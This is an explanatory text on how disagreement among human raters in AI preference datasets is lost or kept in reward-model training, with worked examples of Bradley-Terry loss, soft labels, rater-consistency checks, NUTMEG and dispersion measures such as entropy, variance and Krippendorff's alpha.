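# Measuring Polarization and Disagreement in Human Preference Data for AI

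## Ratings, comparisons and reward models

Preference data are records of people's judgments about the outputs of an AI system, such as which of two answers is better, or how helpful one answer is on a scale of 1 to 5. Developers train language models on these records because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. People often disagree in these judgments. Dispersion is how much their judgments differ, regardless of the pattern. Polarization is the degree to which people form internally similar groups that are far from each other. The usual way of training on preference data discards most of the information about both.

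### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to a language model. The model produces two responses. Several raters, the people who label AI responses, then judge them one at a time or as a pair. The response or pair being labeled is called the item. The developer uses these labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. In the last step, the developer trains the original language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Raters take no part in this step, so any information about their judgments that the reward model did not capture cannot affect the policy.

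Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places RLHF within a longer sequence that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses one for open-ended quality. Its developers gathered no new labels and used an existing open reward model, so other people had already decided how to handle disagreement in the labels behind it. Some preference labels now come from AI systems, and Lambert reports that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

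Raters can score one response, which is a rating, or compare two. Comparisons often offer five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Most developers train on comparisons, and most reduce the graded answer to a winner and a loser, which discards the strength of the preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices do not reveal which preference is stronger. Meta kept the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Comparisons are also relative, so a wrong answer can win if the other is wrong too.

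### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from winners and losers to numerical scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The most common one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Each response has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength. Writing $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

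$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

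For each comparison the developer computes a loss, a number that training tries to lower:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

When the two responses have equal rewards, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is 3 points higher than the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.05, and if it is 3 points lower, the loss rises to 3.05. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the average loss over all comparisons stops falling.

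The formula lets raters differ only through random noise. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, it assumes that a rater values each response at its reward plus noise and picks the one with the higher value. The reward is the same for everyone, and the noise always follows the same distribution. The formula therefore treats a rater who dislikes long answers and consistently chooses the short one as someone who keeps drawing unusual noise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe this as an assumption of shared human intuition. They say it may hold for goals such as safety, but argue that it generally fails where ideas of the right behavior differ with background, culture and belief.

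### How dissent disappears before training

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from two public datasets with several raters per item. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by two experts and two crowdworkers, who marked whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for both datasets. Setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

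Little of this disagreement usually reaches a reward model, because developers first reduce the labels for each item to one. MultiPref's official overall label, for example, is a majority vote. If three raters prefer A and one prefers B, the label is "A wins", the same label a unanimous vote would produce, and the training data don't record the fourth rater's preference. A vote of two against two has no majority, so the developer has to drop the pair, call it a tie or choose one response as the winner.

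*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) filtered out much of the disagreement among its raters. Three raters first scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The team then kept only the three scores that agreed most, so scores of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 would enter the dataset as three 5s. The team's labelling vendor also removed labels from raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than 2 points. Altogether, these steps excluded about half of the labels and left 10,681 pairs. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

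The team took these steps because early tests had shown that agreement among raters was crucial for training. A reward model trained on the filtered data ranked first on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, in June 2024. Clearer guidelines also produced part of the rise in agreement. But a limit on the distance between scores removes sincere dissent as well as careless ratings, and the team itself noted that some differences come from subjectivity or individual preference. The first public release contained only average scores. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, welcome the later release of individual labels and ask other dataset builders to do the same.

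A soft label avoids the majority vote. It is the share of raters who chose each option, and the developer puts that share directly into the loss. If $m$ raters compare A with B, and $C_a$ is 1 when rater $a$ prefers A and 0 otherwise, then

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m} C_a, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\bar{C}\log\sigma(z) - (1-\bar{C})\log\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = r_A - r_B.$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = \bar{C}$, meaning the predicted chance that A wins equals the observed share. For a vote of three to one, the best reward difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With a majority label, the same pair has no best difference, because a larger difference always lowers the loss. Training on each of the four votes separately has the same effect as using the soft label, because the average of the four losses is the formula above.

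The choice between soft and majority labels matters in practice, though the results are more mixed than the algebra suggests. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref with each kind of label, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Soft labels gave smaller reward differences, as expected. They also gave better probabilities on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice) of 0.236, against 0.295 for majority labels. On RewardBench, majority labels did better on both accuracy (75.9% against 71.7%) and Brier score. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every rater's vote lowered the average predicted probability for MultiPref pairs with high agreement from 0.79 to 0.67. But the predictions for divided pairs were similar, so the reward model had not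 learned which pairs divide people.

A Bradley-Terry reward model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the difference between two rewards, so even a perfect fit to soft labels cannot distinguish indifference from polarization. A difference of zero fits equally well whether a hundred raters are indifferent and choose at random, or fifty strongly prefer A and fifty strongly prefer B.

### Four responses with the same average

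The same loss of information occurs with ratings, where it is easier to see. Some developers skip comparisons and train the reward model to predict the rating itself. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, name Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B Reward as an example of this approach, and OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of the Bradley-Terry approach. The usual loss for ratings is the squared error. For a response with ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and average $\bar{y}$, a predicted reward $r$ has the loss

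$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r - y_i)^2 = (r - \bar{y})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \bar{y})^2.$$

The last term measures how far the ratings spread around their average. It does not contain $r$, so changing the predicted reward does not affect it, and the best prediction is $\bar{y}$ no matter how spread out the ratings are.

Four responses, each with 100 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, will serve as test cases for the measures in later sections.

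| Example | Ratings of 1 | Ratings of 2 | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 4 | Ratings of 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed ends | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Near split | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 3 |
| Even spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Middle cluster | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 3 |

A reward model trained on the mean gives all four responses a reward of 3. The policy then gets the same reward for a response that half the raters gave the lowest possible score as for one that nobody rated below 2.

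Switching to comparisons does not help here. If raters compare each of the four responses with a fifth that they all score 3, and prefer whichever they scored higher, Opposed ends and Near split both get 50 votes for and 50 against. Even spread gets 40 for, 40 against and 20 ties, and Middle cluster gets 25 for, 25 against and 50 ties. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the soft label is 0.5 in every case. Keeping the ties separate would distinguish Even spread and Middle cluster from the others, but Opposed ends and Near split would still have identical counts.

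### Three levels of structure

The table shows the ratings of one response, the simplest level at which disagreement can have a structure. The histogram contains all the information, namely whether there are one or two peaks, how far apart the peaks are, and how many raters are at each.

A histogram cannot show whether the same people disagree every time, because it doesn't track each rater's labels across items. For example, two datasets could each contain ten responses with the ratings of Opposed ends. In the first, the same fifty raters give the 5s to all ten responses. In the second, a different random half of the raters gives them each time. The histograms are identical, but only the first dataset contains camps, which are sets of raters who consistently agree with each other and disagree with another set across items. A majority vote discards the record of who gave which label. *Beyond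 Majority Voting* (2026) compares majority voting with methods that keep that record, including a separate model for each rater or for each cluster of raters who tend to agree. These methods need enough labels per rater. By Zhang and colleagues' count, MultiPref's 189 raters labelled about 225 examples each, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters labelled about 75 each. Wang and colleagues add that HelpSteer2's raters seldom labelled the same samples, which leaves few chances to compare raters.

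Disagreement can also show structure when each rater ranks three or more responses to the same prompt. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those shares would give all three responses the same reward in both cases. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response overall and then of the best among the rest, but it still has only one reward per response. When fitted to the two opposed rankings, it gives each a probability of about 17%, although each makes up half the data, and gives about 21% to each of the two orders that begin with B, which no rater chose.

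The first practical question is which measure can distinguish these cases, both the four histograms and the datasets that look the same until one follows individual raters. The second is what a reward model should do differently in each case, which depends partly on why the raters disagreed. Careless labelling calls for better labels, but better labels won't remove disagreement between two groups with settled and opposite tastes.

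## Finding out why raters disagree

Raters disagree for at least four reasons. A rater may make a mistake, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. The task may be underspecified, so raters interpret it differently. Raters may have different tastes, for example in how long an answer should be. They may also hold conflicting values, for example about whether an AI system should help with a risky request.

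How to respond to disagreement depends on its cause. For safety labels, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) recommends better training and quality control when raters make mistakes, clearer rules when the rules are ambiguous, and deliberation about how to accommodate different views when values conflict. It adds that ambiguity and value conflict can be hard to tell apart. A rule that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but making it more precise means choosing whose understanding of freedom and equality to follow.

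### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They studied diverging pairs, where raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they counted a 1-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The rates fall to 11% and 15% if at least one rater on each side must have a significant preference.

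The team read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they would assign the same causes. Cohen's kappa, which here counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which counted overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62. Both measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect, so the coders often assigned different causes to the same pair.

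| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
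| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. In a typical verbosity case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In an underspecified case, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. In a sample of 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance.

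Zhang and colleagues showed that most splits have a plausible explanation, but not how many individual votes were careless. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite this work as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements come from pure annotation error, which the table doesn't quite support. Its last row covers errors in the responses that some raters missed or considered minor, and the list has no category for careless labels. A coder who looks for a sensible reason behind a split will also usually find one, since almost any two responses differ in length or format.

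### Taste and values

"Polarization" may be too strong a word for disagreements that are mostly about length and format. This objection fits HelpSteer2 well, where refusals were a cause in at most 8% of the diverging pairs, but in MultiPref raters often disagreed about refusals. For example, some preferred a response that listed acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and others preferred one that rejected the idea. In 20% of the diverging pairs, both responses refused and raters disagreed about which refusal was better. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, so the share of value conflicts in a dataset depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

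Refusals may also be more common among the sharpest splits. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts disagreement to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, and read the 50 ranked most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused. Only 8 prompts were underspecified. The ranking is based on predicted disagreement rather than raters' votes, but it suggests that extreme splits have different causes from typical ones.

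*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that MultiPref's raters agreed completely on harmlessness in 87.1% of cases. This is probably because most pairs raise no safety question, which leaves raters nothing to disagree about. Raters could still be deeply divided over the few prompts where safety matters.

Polarization describes how raters' preferences are distributed, not how much is at stake. Raters who firmly prefer short responses and raters who firmly prefer long ones are polarized, but a developer can satisfy both groups by letting users choose the length. A similar setting wouldn't resolve a dispute over whether the system should give dangerous instructions, because people who want it to refuse don't want anyone to receive them. A polarization score is therefore more useful if the developer also records what the raters disagreed about.

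### Clusters in three to five ratings

Wang, He and colleagues also examined the shape of the disagreement in both datasets. They treated each HelpSteer2 response's ratings as a small histogram. For helpfulness, 43.5% of responses had ratings at least 2 points apart, 28.2% had separated clusters of ratings, and 24.3% had both low and high ratings. For MultiPref, they converted each vote to a number from −2 (one response is much better) to 2 (the other is much better). On overall preference, 45.6% of pairs had raters on opposite sides and 37.2% had separated clusters. The 45.6% is higher than the 39% that Zhang and colleagues reported, probably because it includes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

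The team concludes that disagreeing ratings often form clusters, especially on subjective attributes. The harmlessness figure fits that conclusion, but HelpSteer2's correctness ratings do not. They had separated clusters in 27.8% of examples, almost the same as for helpfulness, although correctness should be less subjective. Some raters may have missed factual errors that others caught, or scored correctness by their overall impression of the response. Either way, clusters alone are not evidence that raters have different tastes.

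Small samples also produce clusters by accident. Suppose we say a response has separated clusters if its ratings skip a value, as 2, 2, 4 and 4 do. The table shows how likely this is for the four example responses with an average rating of 3, when a developer draws a few raters at random from a large population.

| Example | 3 ratings | 4 ratings | 5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed ends | 75% | 88% | 94% |
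| Near split | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| Even spread | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| Middle cluster | 9% | 5% | 3% |

With three to five ratings, a developer can often distinguish a response that most people find average from one that gets widely varying scores, but can't tell whether those scores form two groups. The Even spread response has no clusters in the population, yet most small samples of its ratings appear to have them. In a quarter of samples of three, the ratings for Opposed ends, the most divided response possible, are all the same. One rater's mistake can also create an apparent cluster, as in 4, 4, 4 and 1.

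### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can identify some slips by asking raters to label the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The team then dropped the slight preferences from its main experiments.

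Inconsistency on this scale could produce a great deal of apparent disagreement. Imagine raters who all lean towards the same response and choose it 80% of the time. Each would repeat their own choice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, the rate in the study. Four such raters would end up on both sides of a pair with probability

$$1 - 0.8^4 - 0.2^4 \approx 59\%.$$

That 59% is higher than the 45.6% in MultiPref, even though these imaginary raters have identical preferences. Ten people are too few to establish how consistent MultiPref's raters were, and ties and obvious winners would lower the 59%. Still, we can't conclude from the number of split votes alone that people have lasting differences.

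How consistently a rater answers varies with the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Raters were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the first. Yet different raters agreed only modestly about overall similarity, with an alpha of 0.37. Because individual raters were so consistent, carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement between them.

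People can also give careful answers without having an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. It found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The paper classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, where the rater has no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels depended partly on the content, since a greeting gives people little to have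 a preference about.

Removing inconsistent raters can shift the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be mechanical, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the filter would make the dataset stricter about harm as well as less noisy.

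Raters who label consistently may still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading every time. Their repeat labels would then match their first ones, so the disagreement would look like a difference in preferences, although clearer instructions might remove it.

### How NUTMEG separates noise from group disagreement

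Repeat labels take time and money, so researchers also try to estimate each rater's reliability from existing labels. Dawid and Skene's influential 1979 method assumes that every item has one true label, and it estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. Raters who often match the probable true labels get more weight, which in turn changes which labels are probable. MACE, a method from 2013, also assumes one true label. Under that assumption, a minority that consistently holds a different view looks like unreliable raters.

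Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relaxed the assumption. In their model each group of raters has its own true label for each item, and the developer specifies in advance who belongs to which group. The model assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each group has a true label for each item. Before any data come in, every label is equally probable.
2. When rater $j$ labels an item, the rater is attentive with probability $\theta_j$, which is the rater's competence.
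3. An attentive rater gives the true label of their group.
4. An inattentive rater picks a label at random according to personal habits $\xi_j$, such as usually clicking the first option.

If rater $j$ belongs to group $k$, and $T_{ik}$ is that group's true label for item $i$, the chance that the rater gives label $a$ is

$$P(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

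where $\mathbf{1}[a = T_{ik}]$ is 1 if $a$ is the true label and 0 otherwise. A fitting algorithm looks for competences and habits that make the observed labels as probable as possible, and calculates how probable each true label is.

Suppose three raters from one group prefer A and two from another prefer B. Each has a competence of 0.8 and picks either option equally often when inattentive, so each gives the true label 90% of the time. If all five share one true label, it is A with 90% probability, and the two who chose B look less competent than before. If each group has its own true label, the first group's is A and the second group's is B, each with about 99% probability. If the second group had only one rater, the probability that its label is B would be 90%, because one rater is more likely to pick the wrong label through inattention than two are.

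Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known true values. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But when the groups almost never disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so a low estimate from real data is weak evidence that two groups differ. Small groups also need many labels. When 30% of raters were in the minority, five labels per item recovered 92% of the minority's true labels, but a 10% minority needed more than 15. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated raters behaved just as NUTMEG assumes.

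The results on real data were mixed. The team used ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and grouped raters by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the individual labels. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, and the team suspects that the groups did not differ systematically.

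The main difficulty in applying NUTMEG to preference data is choosing the groups, because it treats every departure from a group's label as inattention. Preferences about answer length may not follow age or gender. If they don't, a rater who always prefers short answers will look incompetent in any group where most people prefer long ones. A developer could group raters by how they label, but Ivey and colleagues did not test that.

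### A routine for contested items

To check how consistent raters are, a developer can start by having the same raters label a sample of pairs again. The developer should wait several days, reverse the order of the responses, and include a few pairs of identical responses to test attention. The sample should include both pairs that raters agreed on and pairs that split them. Split pairs are more likely to contain a labeling mistake, so using them alone would make raters look less consistent than they are. With 100 repeated labels, a consistency rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeats is worthwhile, but they don't say how many a developer needs.

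Some developers compare raters with an expert instead. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares the two checks mathematically and finds that repeat labels do better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. On an evenly split pair, a careful rater has about a 50% chance of matching the expert, the same as someone who chooses at random.

Where a split remains, the developer can ask raters to explain their choices and review the explanations later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a task in which raters choose among three labels to say whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled 500 items that had divided earlier raters, and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label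 counted as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepted their own explanation, and 37.6% of the items contained an error. Keeping only the labels that raters still stood by increased alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but left an average of 1.5 different labels per item, so error explained much of the disagreement but left much of it unexplained. The method took about 41 hours per rater. It also needs care with preferences, since a rater who reads a good argument for the other response may change their mind without having made an error.

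People also often misreport why they made a choice. Oesterling and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring each rater's rules from their labels. They used a language model to compile 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and marked which ones each text contains. They then fitted a simple model for each rater that predicts the rater's labels from those concepts. Comparing these models can reveal a misunderstanding, such as some raters judging the user's request when the instructions ask about the response. A developer can apply the same idea to style by checking whether a rater tends to choose the shorter response across many pairs.

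The last step is to read the contested items and code the causes of disagreement. At least two people should do this independently and allow several causes per item, as Zhang and colleagues did. They should include codes for careless labels and for splits with no visible cause, and use the repeat labels to help choose among all the codes. If a dissenter switches to the majority's choice the second time, the first vote was probably a slip or a weak preference. If several dissenters repeat their choice and the responses differ mainly in length, taste is the better explanation. The developer can then correct the slips, rewrite unclear instructions and relabel the affected items, and keep every individual vote where the disagreement appears to be sincere.

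## Measuring how much raters disagree

After correcting the slips, a developer may still have thousands of items on which raters sincerely differ, and needs numbers to sort and compare them. Entropy, variance and pairwise disagreement each score one item, while Krippendorff's alpha scores a whole dataset. All four measure dispersion, so none can show whether the raters form groups.

### Scores for one item

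Entropy suits labels that are categories with no order, such as the reason a rater gave for rejecting a response. If $p_c$ is the share of raters who chose category $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where a category that nobody chose adds nothing. The unit is the bit. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which label a random rater gave. For Opposed ends, the question "Was it a 5?" always settles the matter, so the entropy is 1 bit. For Middle cluster, "Was it a 3?" settles it half the time and a second question settles the rest, which makes 1.5 bits. Entropy is zero when all raters agree. With five categories it cannot exceed $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits.

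Pairwise disagreement, which machine learning researchers call Gini impurity, suits the same kind of label and is easier to explain. It is the chance that two labels picked at random from the same item differ:

$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2.$$

This formula can pair a rater with themselves, which matters when there are few raters. If four raters split two against two, $G$ is 0.5, but four of the six pairs of different raters disagree, or 67%. Multiplying $G$ by $m/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of raters, gives the share of pairs of different raters that disagree.

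Variance suits numerical ratings:

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar{y})^2 = \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(y_i-y_j)^2.$$

In the right-hand form, variance is half the average squared gap between two randomly chosen raters. In Opposed ends, two such raters are 4 points apart half the time and agree the other half. The average squared gap is therefore 8, and the variance is 4.

| Example | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise disagreement | Variance |
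|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed ends | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Near split | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Even spread | 2.32 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Middle cluster | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Even spread is the most divided response by entropy, while Opposed ends ties for the least divided. Opposed ends is the most divided by variance, and Middle cluster is the least. The rankings differ because entropy depends only on the share of raters who chose each rating, not on the ratings' values. Changing every 1 in Opposed ends to a 4 would leave its entropy at 1 bit, even though the raters would then almost agree. Variance does depend on the values, so a few distant ratings can outweigh many small differences.

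A developer who sorts five-point ratings by entropy to find controversial responses will therefore put Middle cluster, where nobody is more than a point from the average, above Opposed ends. Variance is the better choice for such ratings, but it treats the steps of the scale as equal and a gap of 4 points as sixteen times as serious as a gap of 1. Its maximum also depends on the average rating. On a scale of 1 to 5, a response with an average of 3 can have a variance of up to 4, but one with an average of 4.5 can't exceed 1.75. If the second response had a variance of 1.5, it would rank below Even spread even though its ratings were almost as divided as its average allows.

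Variance and entropy together do not show the shape of the disagreement. Suppose 25 raters give a response a 1, 50 give it a 3 and 25 give it a 5. The variance is 2, the same as for Even spread, and the entropy is 1.5 bits, the same as for Middle cluster, but only this response's ratings form three separate groups. The next section covers measures that capture shape, such as the Esteban-Ray index and nDFU.

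### When there are only two options

The choice of measure matters much less for a plain vote between A and B. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A, pairwise disagreement is $2p(1-p)$. Coding the votes as 0 and 1 gives a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is half as much. Entropy follows a different curve, but it also rises from zero at a unanimous vote to its maximum at an even split. All three measures therefore rank items in the same order.

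Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether their result depended on the measure of disagreement. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned gun control. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students answered independently. The models disagreed much more on texts that also divided the students. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, the models' average pairwise disagreement was 0.250 on texts that divided the students and 0.075 on the rest. In the other seven, it was 0.239 and 0.085. The pattern was the same with entropy, which averaged 0.551 and 0.178 in the first seven studies and 0.533 and 0.201 in the other seven.

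This result is reassuring for yes-or-no labels, though unsurprising given the algebra, and it does not carry over to longer scales. Suppose 72 of 100 raters give a response a 5 and seven give it each of the other four ratings. Its entropy is 1.42 bits, higher than that of an even split between two ratings, but its pairwise disagreement is lower, at 0.46. Rare labels add more to entropy than to pairwise disagreement, so if they are mostly slips, entropy will exaggerate the disagreement. Having only a few raters, by contrast, tends to make entropy too low.

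### Krippendorff's alpha, step by step

Averaging one of these scores over all items gives a total that is hard to compare across datasets. People who choose at random disagree half the time when they have two options and 80% of the time when they have five. Alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to four steps:

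1. Choose a function $\delta^2(c,k)$ for how far apart two labels $c$ and $k$ are.
2. Compare each label with every other label on the same item, and average the distances. This is the observed disagreement, $D_o$.
3. Compare each label with every other label in the dataset, whichever item it belongs to, and average again. This is the expected disagreement, $D_e$.
4. Divide and subtract from one.

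In symbols, if item $u$ has $m_u$ labels and the dataset has $n$ labels altogether,

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{m_u-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\delta^2(y_{ui},y_{uj}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\delta^2(y_a,y_b), \qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The sum in $D_e$ runs over all pairs of labels in the dataset. Dividing by $m_u-1$ makes each item count in proportion to its number of labels, so alpha can handle items with different numbers of raters. An item with only one label is excluded because it has no pair of labels to compare. If everyone agrees on every item, alpha is 1. If two labels on the same item differ as much, on average, as two labels from anywhere in the dataset, alpha is 0, and if they differ more, alpha is negative.

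The distance function depends on the type of label:

- **Nominal**, for categories with no order: $\delta^2$ is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.
- **Interval**, for numbers with equal steps: $\delta^2(c,k) = (c-k)^2$.
- **Ordinal**, for ordered labels whose steps may be unequal: $\delta^2(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$, where $n_g$ is the number of times raters used label $g$.

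The ordinal function counts how many of the dataset's labels lie between two values, plus half of the labels at each of those values. In Krippendorff's example, raters gave the label 1 nine times, 2 thirteen times and 3 ten times. The distance from 1 to 3 before squaring is $9+13+10-\frac{9+10}{2} = 22.5$. Ordinal distance suits graded comparisons because the step from "slightly better" to "much better" may not equal the step from a tie to "slightly better".

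That example has four raters, twelve items and 40 usable labels. With nominal distance, 20% of the comparisons within items are mismatches, compared with 78% of those across the whole dataset, so alpha is $1 - 0.20/0.78$, or about 0.74. With interval distance, the average squared gap is 0.43 within items and 2.87 across the dataset, so alpha is 0.85. Ordinal distance gives 0.82 for the same labels.

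The gap can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive a political candidate seemed. Ordinal alpha was 0.76 and nominal alpha 0.48, because most disagreements were only one step apart and nominal distance treats these as complete mismatches. Nominal alpha can also be the higher of the two. For the four example responses together, nominal alpha is 0.23 and interval alpha is about 0, because each response gets its own set of ratings (only 1s and 5s for Opposed ends, for instance) even though all four have the same average. An alpha reported without its distance function is therefore hard to interpret, and the developer should choose the function before seeing the results.

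### Easy items raise alpha

With interval distance and many raters per item, alpha has a simple approximate form:

$$\alpha \approx 1-\frac{\text{average variance within items}}{\text{variance of all labels together}}.$$

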